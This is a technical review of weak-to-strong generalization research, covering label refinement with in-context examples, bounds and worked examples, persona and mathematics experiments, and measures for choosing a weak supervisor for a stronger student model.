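In their paper on pretraining, Yao and colleagues take the hull condition to mean that the student must already have the relevant knowledge before weak supervision. Changing how often the student uses each concept cannot teach it a new one.

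### Refinement with in-context examples

Nobody can compute this projection for a real language model, because its concepts aren't available as a list. Somerstep and colleagues instead use in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their procedure, label refinement, has four steps:

1. Choose a few questions with their weak labels to serve as examples.
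2. For each of the remaining questions, write a prompt that contains the examples followed by the question.
3. Have the untuned student answer the prompt, and record its answer as the refined label.
4. Fine-tune the student on the questions and refined labels, without the examples.

With pirate-style examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the question about Billy the Kid in the style of a pirate and correctly named Paul Newman. The examples influence which concept the student uses, but the content comes from the student. The supervisor's factual errors can therefore reach the refined labels only if they change which concept the student uses or if the student repeats them from the examples. The latent-concept model does not include the second possibility.

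The theory treats the choice of concept as Bayesian inference. After $m$ examples $(x_j, y_j')$, the student uses concept $k$ with a probability proportional to

$$\alpha_k\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^m\big(y_j'-\beta_k^\top x_j\big)^2\Big).$$

A concept keeps a high probability if its predictions are close to the weak labels. This inference treats the examples as correct, so it could fail if the supervisor's errors made a wrong concept fit better. Somerstep and colleagues cite earlier work that constructs a transformer able to perform this inference, which doesn't show that trained language models do so.

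Theorem 4.3 limits the loss of a student fitted to $n$ refined labels. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n}+\sum_{k\ne *}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_*}\,e^{-\rho m},\qquad
\rho=\begin{cases}a^2/(36\sigma^2) & \text{for a biased supervisor,}\\[2pt] 1/\big(16(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2)\big) & \text{for a noisy one,}\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The first term is the usual error from fitting $d$ weights to a finite number of labels. The second comes from the probability that the student still gives to wrong concepts. Neither term contains the supervisor's error $\epsilon_w^2$, so the loss can approach zero even if the supervisor never improves. A worse supervisor only increases the number of examples that the student needs.

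For an alignment of 0.8 and a noise variance of 1, the exponent is 0.64/36, or about 0.0178 per example. With 300 examples, the wrong-concept term shrinks by a factor of about 200. Halving the alignment would quadruple the number of examples needed for the same reduction.

The formula for a biased supervisor can't be correct when the noise is very small. Suppose the two concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the supervisor is (0.8, 0), and the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. Even without noise, a single weak label has a 10% probability of being closer to the wrong concept's prediction. The stated exponent grows without limit as $\sigma^2$ falls, which would drive this probability to zero. One step of the proof limits the decay rate to $a^2/9$ at any noise level, so the problem doesn't affect the example with a variance of 1.

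At that variance, the bound is also very pessimistic. In the model, each example adds an average of $a/\sigma^2=0.8$ to the log odds of the right concept. Five examples of average strength would raise those odds from 1:4 to about 14:1. In a real prompt, a paragraph of pirate speech provides far more evidence about the concept than a single number does. The experiments used only two to five examples, for which the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

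Somerstep and colleagues also prove a version for hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving between unobserved states, with the concept determining how they move. As the number of examples grows, the refined label converges to the student's most likely answer under the right concept, if the supervisor's errors are small compared with the differences between concepts.

### Experiments on personas, mathematics and explanations

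Somerstep and colleagues fine-tuned two models available in 2024, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, as students through OpenAI's interface. In the persona task, the supervisors were Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and a small Gemma model, each instructed to answer as a pirate. The students never received this instruction.

The training set contained 100 questions. Each student then answered shortened, 100-question versions of two benchmarks, TruthfulQA (questions that often elicit false answers) and AlpacaEval (general instructions). GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style.

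Training directly on the weak labels taught the style but lowered the content score substantially below the untuned student's. One GPT-3.5-Turbo model trained this way, when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", replied in a pirate voice and gave no rhymes. Training on refined labels kept the content score close to or above the untuned student's.

Somerstep and colleagues also tested two methods based on work by Burns and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini as the student. In bootstrapping, the supervisor trains GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. Burns and colleagues also added a term to make students more confident, but using it requires access to the student's weights. The second method is a substitute that trains the student on two answers to each question, one from the supervisor and one from the student. The table gives the content score followed by the style score on TruthfulQA.

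| Supervisor | Refinement | Bootstrapping | Both models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.33, 7.99 | 3.79, 8.42 | 7.92, 2.38 |
| Gemma | 7.07, 7.70 | 5.29, 8.47 | 6.45, 5.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.07, 7.85 | 3.12, 7.87 | 7.18, 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 7.58, 5.70 | 2.88, 4.49 | 6.14, 3.57 |

Refinement was the only method that scored above 5.5 on both measures with every supervisor. Bootstrapping usually transferred slightly more style but lost much of the content. Mixing in the student's own answers mostly had the opposite effect, as Proposition 3.2 predicts for a larger $\eta$. On AlpacaEval, refinement again scored high on content (8.08 to 8.26), but only 4.10 to 6.71 on style.

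In the mathematics task, the supervisors were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma, fine-tuned on correct solutions. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on the weak labels never improved it and often made it substantially worse, but training it on refined labels did improve it. For GPT-4o-mini, training on refined labels worked better than training on the weak labels, but the result was little better than the untuned model.

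These results are good evidence that direct training can damage a capable student. They are weaker evidence that refinement works by identifying a concept, because it is unclear what concept the student infers from a few worked solutions. GPT-3.5-Turbo might also have improved by training on its own solutions without seeing any weak labels, but the experiment did not test this.

The third task was to explain scientific ideas through analogies. Refinement again taught the technique without the loss of accuracy that direct training caused. In a variant of refinement, the student first describes the supervisor's style in one sentence, then answers the questions in that style. This variant also produced higher style scores than direct training on weak labels in both the persona and explanation tasks.

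In a further experiment, inferring the concept caused harm. Somerstep and colleagues wanted the student to learn to write about women more often. The labels were biographies of women in 52 male-dominated jobs, with factual errors that a language model had inserted. A student asked to infer the values behind these labels picked up toxic ones, because the labels misrepresented the women's achievements. They therefore had the student improve each biography separately, without inferring the values behind the labels.

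| Training of GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy (0–10) | Share of stories about women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.76 | 0.92 |
| On the corrupted biographies | 6.81 | 1.00 |
| On the improved biographies | 8.77 | 0.98 |

The model rules out this failure by assuming that the supervisor's errors don't resemble any of the student's other concepts. A language model trained on web text can imitate careless or prejudiced writers, so the assumption may often fail in practice.

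### The limits of refinement

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) ask whether any method could do better than refinement. They replace the linear concepts with more general ones, let the choice of concept depend on the question, and allow the target to be a mixture of several concepts.

The main assumption is that the untuned student and the ideal student differ only in how often they use each concept. Given a question and a concept, both produce the same distribution of answers. The supervisor's answers for a given concept can differ from those the student would expect of it. Nobody observes the concepts or the ideal student's answers. A method succeeds if its output converges to the ideal student's answers as the data grows. A problem counts as non-trivial only if neither the weak labels nor the untuned student's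 outputs would be enough alone.

Direct training fails for the same reason as before. It fits a compromise between the weak labels and the untuned student's outputs. Both are biased, so the compromise generally is too, and more data only makes the student converge to the wrong function.

Refinement leaves a different error. The refined labels follow the distribution

$$\sum_k p(y\mid x,k)\,\hat q(k\mid x),\qquad \hat q(k\mid x)=\sum_{k'}q(k'\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,k'),$$

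where $q(k'\mid x)$ is the probability that the ideal student uses concept $k'$, and $P(k\mid x,k')$ is the probability that the student infers $k$ from labels that come from $k'$. The answers within each concept are right, but the proportions are wrong whenever the student confuses concepts. If a tenth of the refined labels are in plain English when all of them should be in pirate speech, a student trained on them will learn to use plain English a tenth of the time. Adding more questions doesn't change this proportion.

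This result is compatible with Theorem 4.3, in which the loss approaches zero, because the theorem also lets the number of examples in each prompt grow. With a fixed number of examples, some probability remains on every concept that could have produced them. In the earlier calculation, five average examples left about 7% of the probability on the wrong concept.

Somerstep and colleagues also analyse refinement that corrects one weak label at a time, so the student must infer the concept from a single answer. This works well when the concepts lead to very different answers to a question, but the error remains large when they lead to similar answers, or when the supervisor's answers differ a lot from those the student would predict under the right concept.

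They propose an alternative, described as an idealized oracle, that estimates the concepts explicitly. It fits one mixture model to the untuned student's data and another to the weak labels, then matches each concept in the second to the closest one in the first. The final model takes its concept proportions from the weak labels and its answers from the student, so none of the supervisor's errors within each concept carry over.

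They prove that this procedure converges to the ideal student if the data determine both mixtures and if each of the supervisor's concepts is closer to its counterpart than to any other concept, by a clear margin. Convergence can be slow. For one class of regression mixtures, the estimation error shrinks roughly as the eighth root of the smaller dataset's size, so halving the error would take about 256 times as much data. They also assume the forms of the distributions are known, which isn't true of language models.

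They tested the idea on the pirate task with GPT-4o-mini as the student, treating the untuned model as a mixture of a desirable and an undesirable persona. They grouped its answers into clusters, selected the cluster closest to the weak labels, and fine-tuned the student on it. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona. This test assumes away much of the difficulty, because clustering can't find a concept that doesn't appear in the sampled answers, and an ordinary model almost never talks like a pirate unprompted.

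In a second comparison, on GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better when trained on refined labels than on weak ones, and better still when trained on solutions written by GPT-4o, which Somerstep and colleagues use as a substitute for the oracle. But GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so its solutions may contain reasoning that the student can't produce under any concept. The gap between training on refined labels and training on GPT-4o's solutions therefore can't be attributed to refinement alone.

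## Predicting the gain and choosing a supervisor

Someone with several possible supervisors wants the one whose labels will produce the most accurate student. The theories suggest four things to measure, some of which require true labels or a trained student.

| Measurement | Trained students | Use of true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error minus misfit | One for each supervisor | To measure each supervisor's error |
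| Student features that the supervisor lacks | None | None, apart from tuning |
| Similarity of the two models' predictions | None, but the untrained student must be able to answer | To measure both models' accuracy |
| Inherited error | One for each supervisor | To compare the students |

### The supervisor's error minus the misfit

Charikar and colleagues suggest training one student for each supervisor, subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error, and deploying the student with the smallest difference. Under realizability, this difference is an upper bound on the student's loss, and it equals the loss when the student is a linear head trained with no penalty.

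Neither quantity is enough alone. Suppose again that the inputs are three coin flips, the target is (2, 1, 0) and the student's only features are $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's loss | Misfit | Difference, which is the student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2.2, 1, 1) | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| B: (2, 1.6, 0) | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| C: (1, 1, 1.2) | 2.44 | 1.44 | 1.00 |

A produces the best student, although B is the most accurate supervisor and C has the largest misfit. Almost all of A's error is on $x_3$, which the student can't represent, so the student inherits little of it. The student inherits all of B's error. Misfit measures only the error that the student doesn't inherit, so it can't be used to determine how much error C's student inherits.

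The next table shows the rule applied to the eight supervisors in each molecule experiment. The last column is the Spearman rank correlation between the rule's ordering and the ordering by true error, calculated from the averages that Charikar and colleagues report. It is 1 if the orderings match and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Error of the student chosen by the rule | Lowest error of the eight students | Rank correlation |
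|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| ESOL | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| FreeSolv | 5.00 | 3.84 | 0.57 |

The rule's choice of supervisor gives the best student on Lipop and ESOL but only the fourth best on FreeSolv. On Lipop and ESOL, the chosen supervisor was also the largest, with 96 features. Always choosing the largest supervisor would have given the same students on those two datasets and a student with an error of 4.78 on FreeSolv, so these results don't show that the rule is better than choosing by size.

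The rule can misrank supervisors when the student can't represent the target. If the target in the example becomes (2, 1, 0.5), the differences for A, B and C are −0.71, 0.61 and 0.05, and their students' losses are 0.29, 0.61 and 1.25. The rule still ranks A first, but it now ranks C above B, even though C's student has the higher loss.

Measuring the supervisor's error requires true labels, and anyone who has those labels can score the trained students directly, without assuming realizability. The rule is therefore most useful when the supervisors' errors are already known, for example from published test results, but the labelled examples are not available.

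### Features that the supervisor lacks

Xue and colleagues propose a measure that needs neither task labels nor a trained student. It uses the features that the two pretrained models compute for the same $n$ inputs. For each model, drop the feature directions that vary little, and let $K$ be the table of inner products between the remaining features of every pair of inputs. Then define

$$P = \tfrac1n K\left(\tfrac1n K+\beta I\right)^{-1}.$$

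Multiplying a list of $n$ labels by $P$ gives the outputs of a linear head fitted to those labels with ridge regression. This multiplication preserves patterns that the features express strongly and shrinks the others. The number $\beta$ combines the ridge penalty with any other regularization.

Let $y$ be the list of true labels for the $n$ inputs. The supervisor learned from other inputs, but with enough data from the same distribution its outputs on these ones are close to $P_w y$. The student fits those outputs and produces about $P_sP_wy$. The same model trained on true labels would produce about $P_sy$, so the weak labels cost the student

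$$P_s y - P_sP_w y = P_s(I-P_w)\,y .$$

This is the part of the target that the supervisor can't learn but the student can. Xue and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, the mean square of this part approaches the mean squared difference between the student and the ceiling.

The formula still contains the true labels. To remove them, Xue and colleagues use the operator norm $\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\rVert_{\text{op}}$, the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch any list of labels. The mean squared difference is at most the square of this norm times the mean square of the labels, and the labels are the same for every supervisor. The norm lies between 0 and 1 and is small when the supervisor can express nearly everything the student can. The norm should track the student's error because the square root of the student's loss is at most the square root of the mean squared difference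 plus the square root of the ceiling's loss.

The norm describes the worst possible target, which may not be the actual one. With the target (2, 1, 0.5), the earlier supervisor with features $x_2$ and $x_3$ gave the student a loss of 4.25, and the supervisor with $x_2$ and $x_1+x_3$ gave it 0.81. Their norms are 1 and 0.71, so the supervisor with the smaller norm is better here. But if the target is (0, 1, 0.5), the losses are 0.25 and 0.31, and the supervisor with the larger norm is slightly better.

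Xue and colleagues tested the measure in three settings, each with one student and many supervisors.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Trained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 two-layer transformers | ESOL, FreeSolv, Lipop | Linear head |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Linear head |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, CosmosQA | All weights |

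They report strong rank correlations between the norm and the student's error across all three settings. The norm also predicted the error better than size did. Some molecule supervisors with 64 features produced better students than some with 128, probably because they had been pretrained for longer, and the norm reflected this. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B, the norm predicted the student's error well, but neither the number of features nor the number of main feature directions did.

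A harder test would compare the norm with the supervisor's own accuracy. A supervisor that can express most of what the student can is likely to be accurate, so the two measures may often agree.

The measure also depends on two settings, $\beta$ and the cutoff for dropping directions. Without any penalty, the norm is exactly 1 whenever the student has more feature directions than the supervisor, because at least one of them must be orthogonal to everything the supervisor can express. Differences between small supervisors therefore come from the settings. For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues also found that features from the last layer worked less well than activations from the whole network. They needed the students' errors to make this comparison, so someone without true labels would have to use settings and features chosen on other tasks.

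A larger overlap between the two models' features tends to lower this norm, which is a good sign in Xue and colleagues' theory. In Dong and colleagues' theory, a larger overlap (correlation dimension) is bad because the student copies more of the supervisor's noise. The theories concern different errors. Xue and colleagues assume enough data for label noise to have little effect on the main features, which leaves only the error from what the supervisor can't express. Using overlap to choose a supervisor therefore requires knowing which kind of error dominates.

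### Similarity of predictions

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compares what the models answer instead of their features. Its similarity score is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate. For example, if two models answer yes-or-no questions with 80% and 70% accuracy, independent errors would make them agree 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. If they actually agree 81% of the time, the score is 0.19/0.38 = 0.5. The observed agreement requires no true labels, but the expected agreement does, because it depends on how much probability each model gives to the correct answers.

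The experiment paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 text tasks, for 180 training runs. The researchers measured how similar the supervisor and student were before weak-to-strong training, then how much the student improved on its initial accuracy. Students that had been less similar to their supervisor tended to improve more (correlation −0.85).

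Much of this correlation reflects the initial difference in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for that difference weakens the correlation to −0.35, so similarity explains about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement, compared with 72% of the total variation before the adjustment. The 180 runs are also not independent, because they share seven models and 15 tasks.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
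|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5 |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3 |

On average, students improved by 7.4 points over their untrained performance but beat their supervisors by only 3.3. A supervisor that is much better than the untrained student can cause a large improvement even if the student only copies it.

The paper argues that the student benefits from information that the supervisor has and the student lacks. The weakly trained student correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong. Some of these correct answers may come from random differences between training runs, since a second student trained on true labels would probably get some of them right too. A student that correctly answered every question that either the supervisor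 or the student trained on true labels got right would have an accuracy of 89.2%, which is above the usual ceiling.

These results are better evidence about which tasks will benefit than about which supervisor to choose for a given task, because the comparison pools 15 tasks and uses only four supervisors. Low similarity alone is also not enough, because a supervisor that guesses at random has a similarity of about zero to any student, but its labels contain no information about the task.

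### Choosing by inherited error

Li and Cai base their criterion on inherited error. For a linear head with no penalty, this is the only part of the student's loss that depends on the supervisor, so the best supervisor is the one with the smallest inherited error, however inaccurate it is overall. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's loss is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

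The criterion also applies to mixtures of labels. Training a linear student on a weighted average of several supervisors' labels gives the same result as taking the same weighted average of students trained on each supervisor separately. One can therefore train each student once and then search for the best weights. The table shows this for supervisors A and B from the first example, with the original target (2, 1, 0).

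| Labels | Loss of the labels | Student's loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.04 | 0.040 | 1.00 |
| B only | 0.36 | 0.360 | 0 |
| 26% A and 74% B, the most accurate mixture | 0.27 | 0.201 | 0.07 |
| 90% A and 10% B, the best mixture for the student | 0.85 | 0.036 | 0.81 |

The most accurate labels produce a student with more than five times the loss of the best student. These labels come mainly from B because A is inaccurate on $x_3$, but the student would have removed that error anyway. Li and Cai prove that accuracy-based weights can be arbitrarily worse, as measured by the ratio of the students' losses in excess of the ceiling's loss.

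Choosing the largest gain doesn't give the best student either. A alone has the largest gain, but adding a little of B lowers the student's loss because the errors the student inherits from A and B are uncorrelated and partly average out. So whether another supervisor helps depends on how its inherited error relates to the current mixture's, and a supervisor that is poor by itself can still help.

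Inherited error can't be calculated without knowing the target. To compare two students $s_1$ and $s_2$, however, it is enough to know

$$L(s_1,f^*)-L(s_2,f^*)=\mathbb{E}[s_1^2]-\mathbb{E}[s_2^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(s_1-s_2)\big].$$

Only the last term requires true labels. For A and B, the first two terms give 5.84 − 6.56 = −0.72 and the last adds 0.40, so A's student has a loss 0.32 lower than B's.

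Unlabelled data can't replace this term. Li and Cai add a second supervisor to the earlier example, where two opposite targets were indistinguishable without true labels. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 for one target and the reverse for the other. Without true labels, any method of choosing weights has an expected loss at least 0.25 above the best possible for one of the targets. A label-free measure such as the norm can therefore be reliable only with further assumptions about how the supervisors' errors relate to the target.

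The number of true labels needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how many features the student has. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ true labels, Li and Cai give a method whose expected loss exceeds that of the best weights by at most $v(m-1)/n$, where $v$ is an upper limit on the average squared label at any input. For example, if $v$ is 5, the excess with five supervisors and 1,000 labels is at most 0.02. The bound assumes enough unlabelled data to calculate the other terms exactly.

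If there are many true labels, it is better to train the student on them directly, because every mixture of supervisors inherits an error that no choice of weights can remove. Suppose the label noise has variance 1, the target effectively uses 100 of the student's features, and the best mixture of five supervisors leaves an inherited error of 0.05. By Li and Cai's approximation for Gaussian features, the mixture then loses its advantage over direct training at about (100 − 4)/0.05, or roughly 1,900 labels.

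Li and Cai use synthetic data in all of their tests. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were equally likely in every direction, but 0.34 when errors were concentrated in some directions. They leave open whether accuracy and value diverge this much among real supervisors.

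## Testing the assumptions against full fine-tuning

Many of the premises behind the exact results hold for a linear probe because of how researchers build the student. But in most of the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the student was a large pretrained model in which every weight could be updated. Its features may change during training, it may be able to copy its supervisor almost completely, and it may output text instead of a number or a class.

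### Fixed features

The misfit theorem requires a fixed representation, and later work on misfit often keeps this assumption. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025), for example, covers a broad family of classification losses, but its student is still a trained head on a fixed representation.

Full fine-tuning can satisfy a version of the premise if the weights $\theta$ stay close to their pretrained values $\theta_0$. The model's output is then approximately linear in the change:

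$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

In the kernel regime, training all the weights amounts to fitting a linear head on fixed features. Each feature is the gradient of the pretrained model's output with respect to one weight. The regime is named after the neural tangent kernel, a table of the inner products of these gradients for every pair of inputs. Dong and colleagues rely on this regime to extend their results from linear probes to full fine-tuning.

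One of their sources is *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied 14 text-classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model pretrained to fill in missing words. They turned each task into a missing-word problem. For a film review, the model might have to choose between "great" and "terrible" after "It was". With 16 or 64 labelled examples per class, a linear model on the gradient features consistently came close to fine-tuning on 12 tasks. On 8 of them, fine-tuning consistently behaved as the kernel regime predicts.

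The criteria were lenient. The linear approximation had to reproduce only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could change by up to twice their original size on average. The result also depended on the prompt. For question classification, where the prompt was just a colon, the kernel model scored 56.0% with 16 examples per class and fine-tuning scored 80.3%. The proof by Malladi and colleagues assumes that a wide enough pretrained model already solves the prompted task, so fine-tuning needs to change little, but a model with a randomly initialized head violates this assumption.

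The student models in Burns et al. probably violated this assumption too, at least on the preference task, where the head started from the model's output weights for an arbitrary token. They also trained on half of each dataset instead of a few dozen examples.

More recent measurements on larger models give conflicting answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, compared publicly released models with linear approximations around the models they started from. For four models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems, the KL divergence between the model and its approximation was 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, it was 12.7 and 17.9. At 12.7, the approximation underestimates the probability of the tokens the real model produces by a factor of about 340,000, as a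 geometric average. The supervised models' features had also moved much further than those of the models trained by reinforcement learning.

Training on weak labels is normally supervised, so this is evidence against the kernel regime. But the two supervised models had been trained extensively on reasoning data, which may have moved them much further than two passes over a classification dataset would. Training length also mattered in reinforcement learning, where the linear approximation began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps.

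*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a more stable kernel. Fine-tuning a language model changed the kernel's size but barely changed its direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the kernels before and after. If only the size changes, the student learns faster or slower but in the same order, and most of the theory for fixed features still applies.

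However, this similarity depends mostly on the kernel's largest directions. Suppose a kernel has one direction with eigenvalue 1 and another with eigenvalue 0.1. If training replaces the second direction with an entirely new one with the same eigenvalue, the cosine similarity is still 0.990. In the random-feature theories, the supervisor's errors lie mainly in directions with small eigenvalues, and those directions could change even when the overall similarity is high.

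A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights can keep training closer to the kernel regime. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that, for squared loss, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ limits this distance after training time $t$ to a constant times $(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$. Without a penalty, the limit is the same constant times $t$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and $t = 100$, the limit is about 10 times the constant with the penalty and 100 times without it. But their bound on the difference between the model and its linear approximation still grows with training time, and they warn that too strong a penalty makes the fine-tuned model less accurate.

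If the kernel does stay fixed, many of the results for linear students carry over with one change. The student now starts from its pretrained function $f_0$ instead of from zero, so a stopped or penalized student is $f_s = f_0 + T(f_w - f_0)$. Its error is

$$f_s-f^* = Te - \big[(f^*-f_0) - T(f^*-f_0)\big].$$

The second term now contains only the part of the target that pretraining did not supply. Suppose the true value is 2, the supervisor outputs 3, and training stops when the student is halfway from its starting value to the supervisor's output. A student that starts from 0 ends at 1.5, with a squared error of 0.25, while one that starts from 1.5 ends at 2.25, with a squared error of 0.06. Good pretraining therefore reduces the accuracy lost by stopping before the student copies the supervisor's error.

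### What fine-tuning on weak labels does to the features

Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes on the final layer of their models, averaged over some of their text tasks.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the pretrained model, true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe on true labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

The first and last rows show that a linear head on the pretrained final layer couldn't fully represent most of these tasks, so realizability fails for that kind of student. The middle row shows that training on weak labels closed 60% of the difference. The student's features became better suited to the true labels, even though fine-tuning used none of them.

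This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which training leaves the student's feature space unchanged. It doesn't rule out the kernel regime, because a final layer contains only some of the gradient features, and a probe can amplify small shifts in that layer. The 78% is the accuracy of the second probe, which was fitted on true labels, and the weakly trained student's own outputs were noticeably less accurate. Part of the improvement may come from training on the task's text rather than from the weak labels, since the comparison didn't include a model fine-tuned on the text alone.

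Changing the features can also do harm. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves that when the pretrained features are good, full fine-tuning does worse than linear probing in directions absent from the training data. It proposes fitting a linear head first and then fine-tuning everything. Burns and colleagues tried this and found no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. But their test and training questions came from the same datasets, so the experiment wouldn't have shown much of the damage the proof describes.

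Weak-to-strong gains don't require the student's features to change. When Burns and colleagues froze both models and trained only linear heads, the results followed the same pattern as full fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning worked better. They also put five weakly labelled examples in the student's prompt, without changing any weights. On seven text tasks, this matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels for the largest students. Theories that assume fixed features therefore describe a real effect, but they may leave out part of the gain from full fine-tuning.

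### Training to the best fit

The misfit theorem also assumes that training finds the student's best fit to the weak labels. The theorem then guarantees a gain only if this best fit still differs from the supervisor. A large model has far more weights than there are weak labels, so even its linear approximation can normally fit every label exactly. With enough training, the misfit on the training inputs falls to zero. The measured misfit therefore depends on when training stops and how many labels there are, as well as on what the student can represent.

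Burns and colleagues saw the effect of stopping time most clearly on the preference task. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen the whole dataset once. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the supervisor's systematic errors rather than memorizing examples through repetition. It learned these errors later than the task itself, as early-stopping theory predicts. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training.

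To estimate the cost, they used the true labels to pick the best stopping point. This raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on the preference task, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On the text tasks, it added 15 points compared with the end of training and 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. Using weak labels to choose the stopping point therefore gave only about a third of the possible benefit. These figures may be slightly too high, because the highest of several noisy accuracy measurements tends to overstate the true accuracy.

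As in the random-feature example, misfit can't replace the true labels, because it keeps falling throughout training. Adding disagreement doesn't necessarily help either. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels in preliminary experiments, the students matched their supervisors less closely, especially early in training, but were no more accurate. Stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank updates (which restrict how each layer can change) also didn't significantly improve results. Under theories based on regularization, the right penalty can help an unregularized student, but these students already trained for only a short time, which may have regularized them. Also, weight decay normally pulls weights towards zero, while the penalty Rahimi Afzal and colleagues studied pulls them towards their pretrained values.

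### Why larger students agree less with their supervisors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors on test inputs, and that the trend was strongest where the supervisor was wrong. This is the opposite of what would happen if training always found the best fit, because adding capacity could then only bring a student closer to the weak labels it trains on.

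The main text of their paper says these students trained without early stopping, but the appendix says training on the text tasks stopped early based on weak labels. Early stopping can't fully explain the trend, since agreement also fell with size on chess puzzles and the preference task, where they didn't use it.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports that larger students agree less with their supervisor's mistakes. It suggests that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data is limited. This would fit the representation-based theories, in which a better representation makes the target easier to learn and the supervisor's errors harder to learn. With two classes, though, a student that disagrees with a mistake is correct, so lower agreement only means that larger students correct more of the mistakes. The same trend in cross-entropy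 is somewhat more informative, because it also reflects how confident the students were.

Students still agreed with their supervisors at a high rate, often well above the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if the students repeated some mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of inputs, and the student agrees with it on 95% of those and on 60% of the others, they agree on 84.5% of inputs overall.

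| Supervisor | Student agrees | Student disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right (70%) | 66.5% | 3.5%, new mistakes |
| Wrong (30%) | 18%, repeated mistakes | 12%, corrections |

The student is 78.5% accurate, a gain of 8.5 points over the supervisor, and its total agreement with the supervisor is 84.5%. The total agreement and the supervisor's accuracy alone imply that both models are wrong on at least 84.5 − 70 = 14.5% of inputs.

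The bounds in Xu et al. and Lang et al. don't assume a best fit within a limited class, but those in Lang et al. do assume that the student gives similar inputs the same label. Burns et al. tried to encourage this by having students rephrase the inputs and penalizing them for answering the two versions differently. This brought no improvement on the datasets they selected. The students may already have been consistent, or the supervisor may have mislabelled whole neighbourhoods of similar inputs, which consistency can't correct.

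### Errors that the student can express

Every gain in the linear theories comes from a mismatch between the supervisor's errors and what the student learns from them. Dong and colleagues attribute this mismatch to low overlap between the models' features, and Somerstep and colleagues assume the supervisor's errors don't look like another concept the student knows. Two models pretrained on similar data could easily violate both conditions, because they may have learned the same shortcuts and misconceptions.

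In the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, the GPT-4-family models had the same general architecture and pretraining data, yet students still outperformed their supervisors. Shared pretraining therefore doesn't prevent a gain, though it may have reduced the gain here. Measuring that reduction would require supervisors of similar accuracy with different pretraining.

A student may repeat the weak model's mistakes because it learned them from the weak labels, or because it would make them whatever labels it trained on. Training the same model on true labels helps to separate these causes. In the table above, the student repeats mistakes on 18% of inputs. If the same model trained on true labels is wrong on only 10% of inputs, true labels would have prevented the repeated mistakes on at least 8% of inputs.

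The performance gap recovered does not reflect mistakes that the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all make. Questions that all three get wrong cancel out of both the numerator and the denominator, so a student can recover 100% of the gap and still make every error that its supervisor shares with the ceiling.

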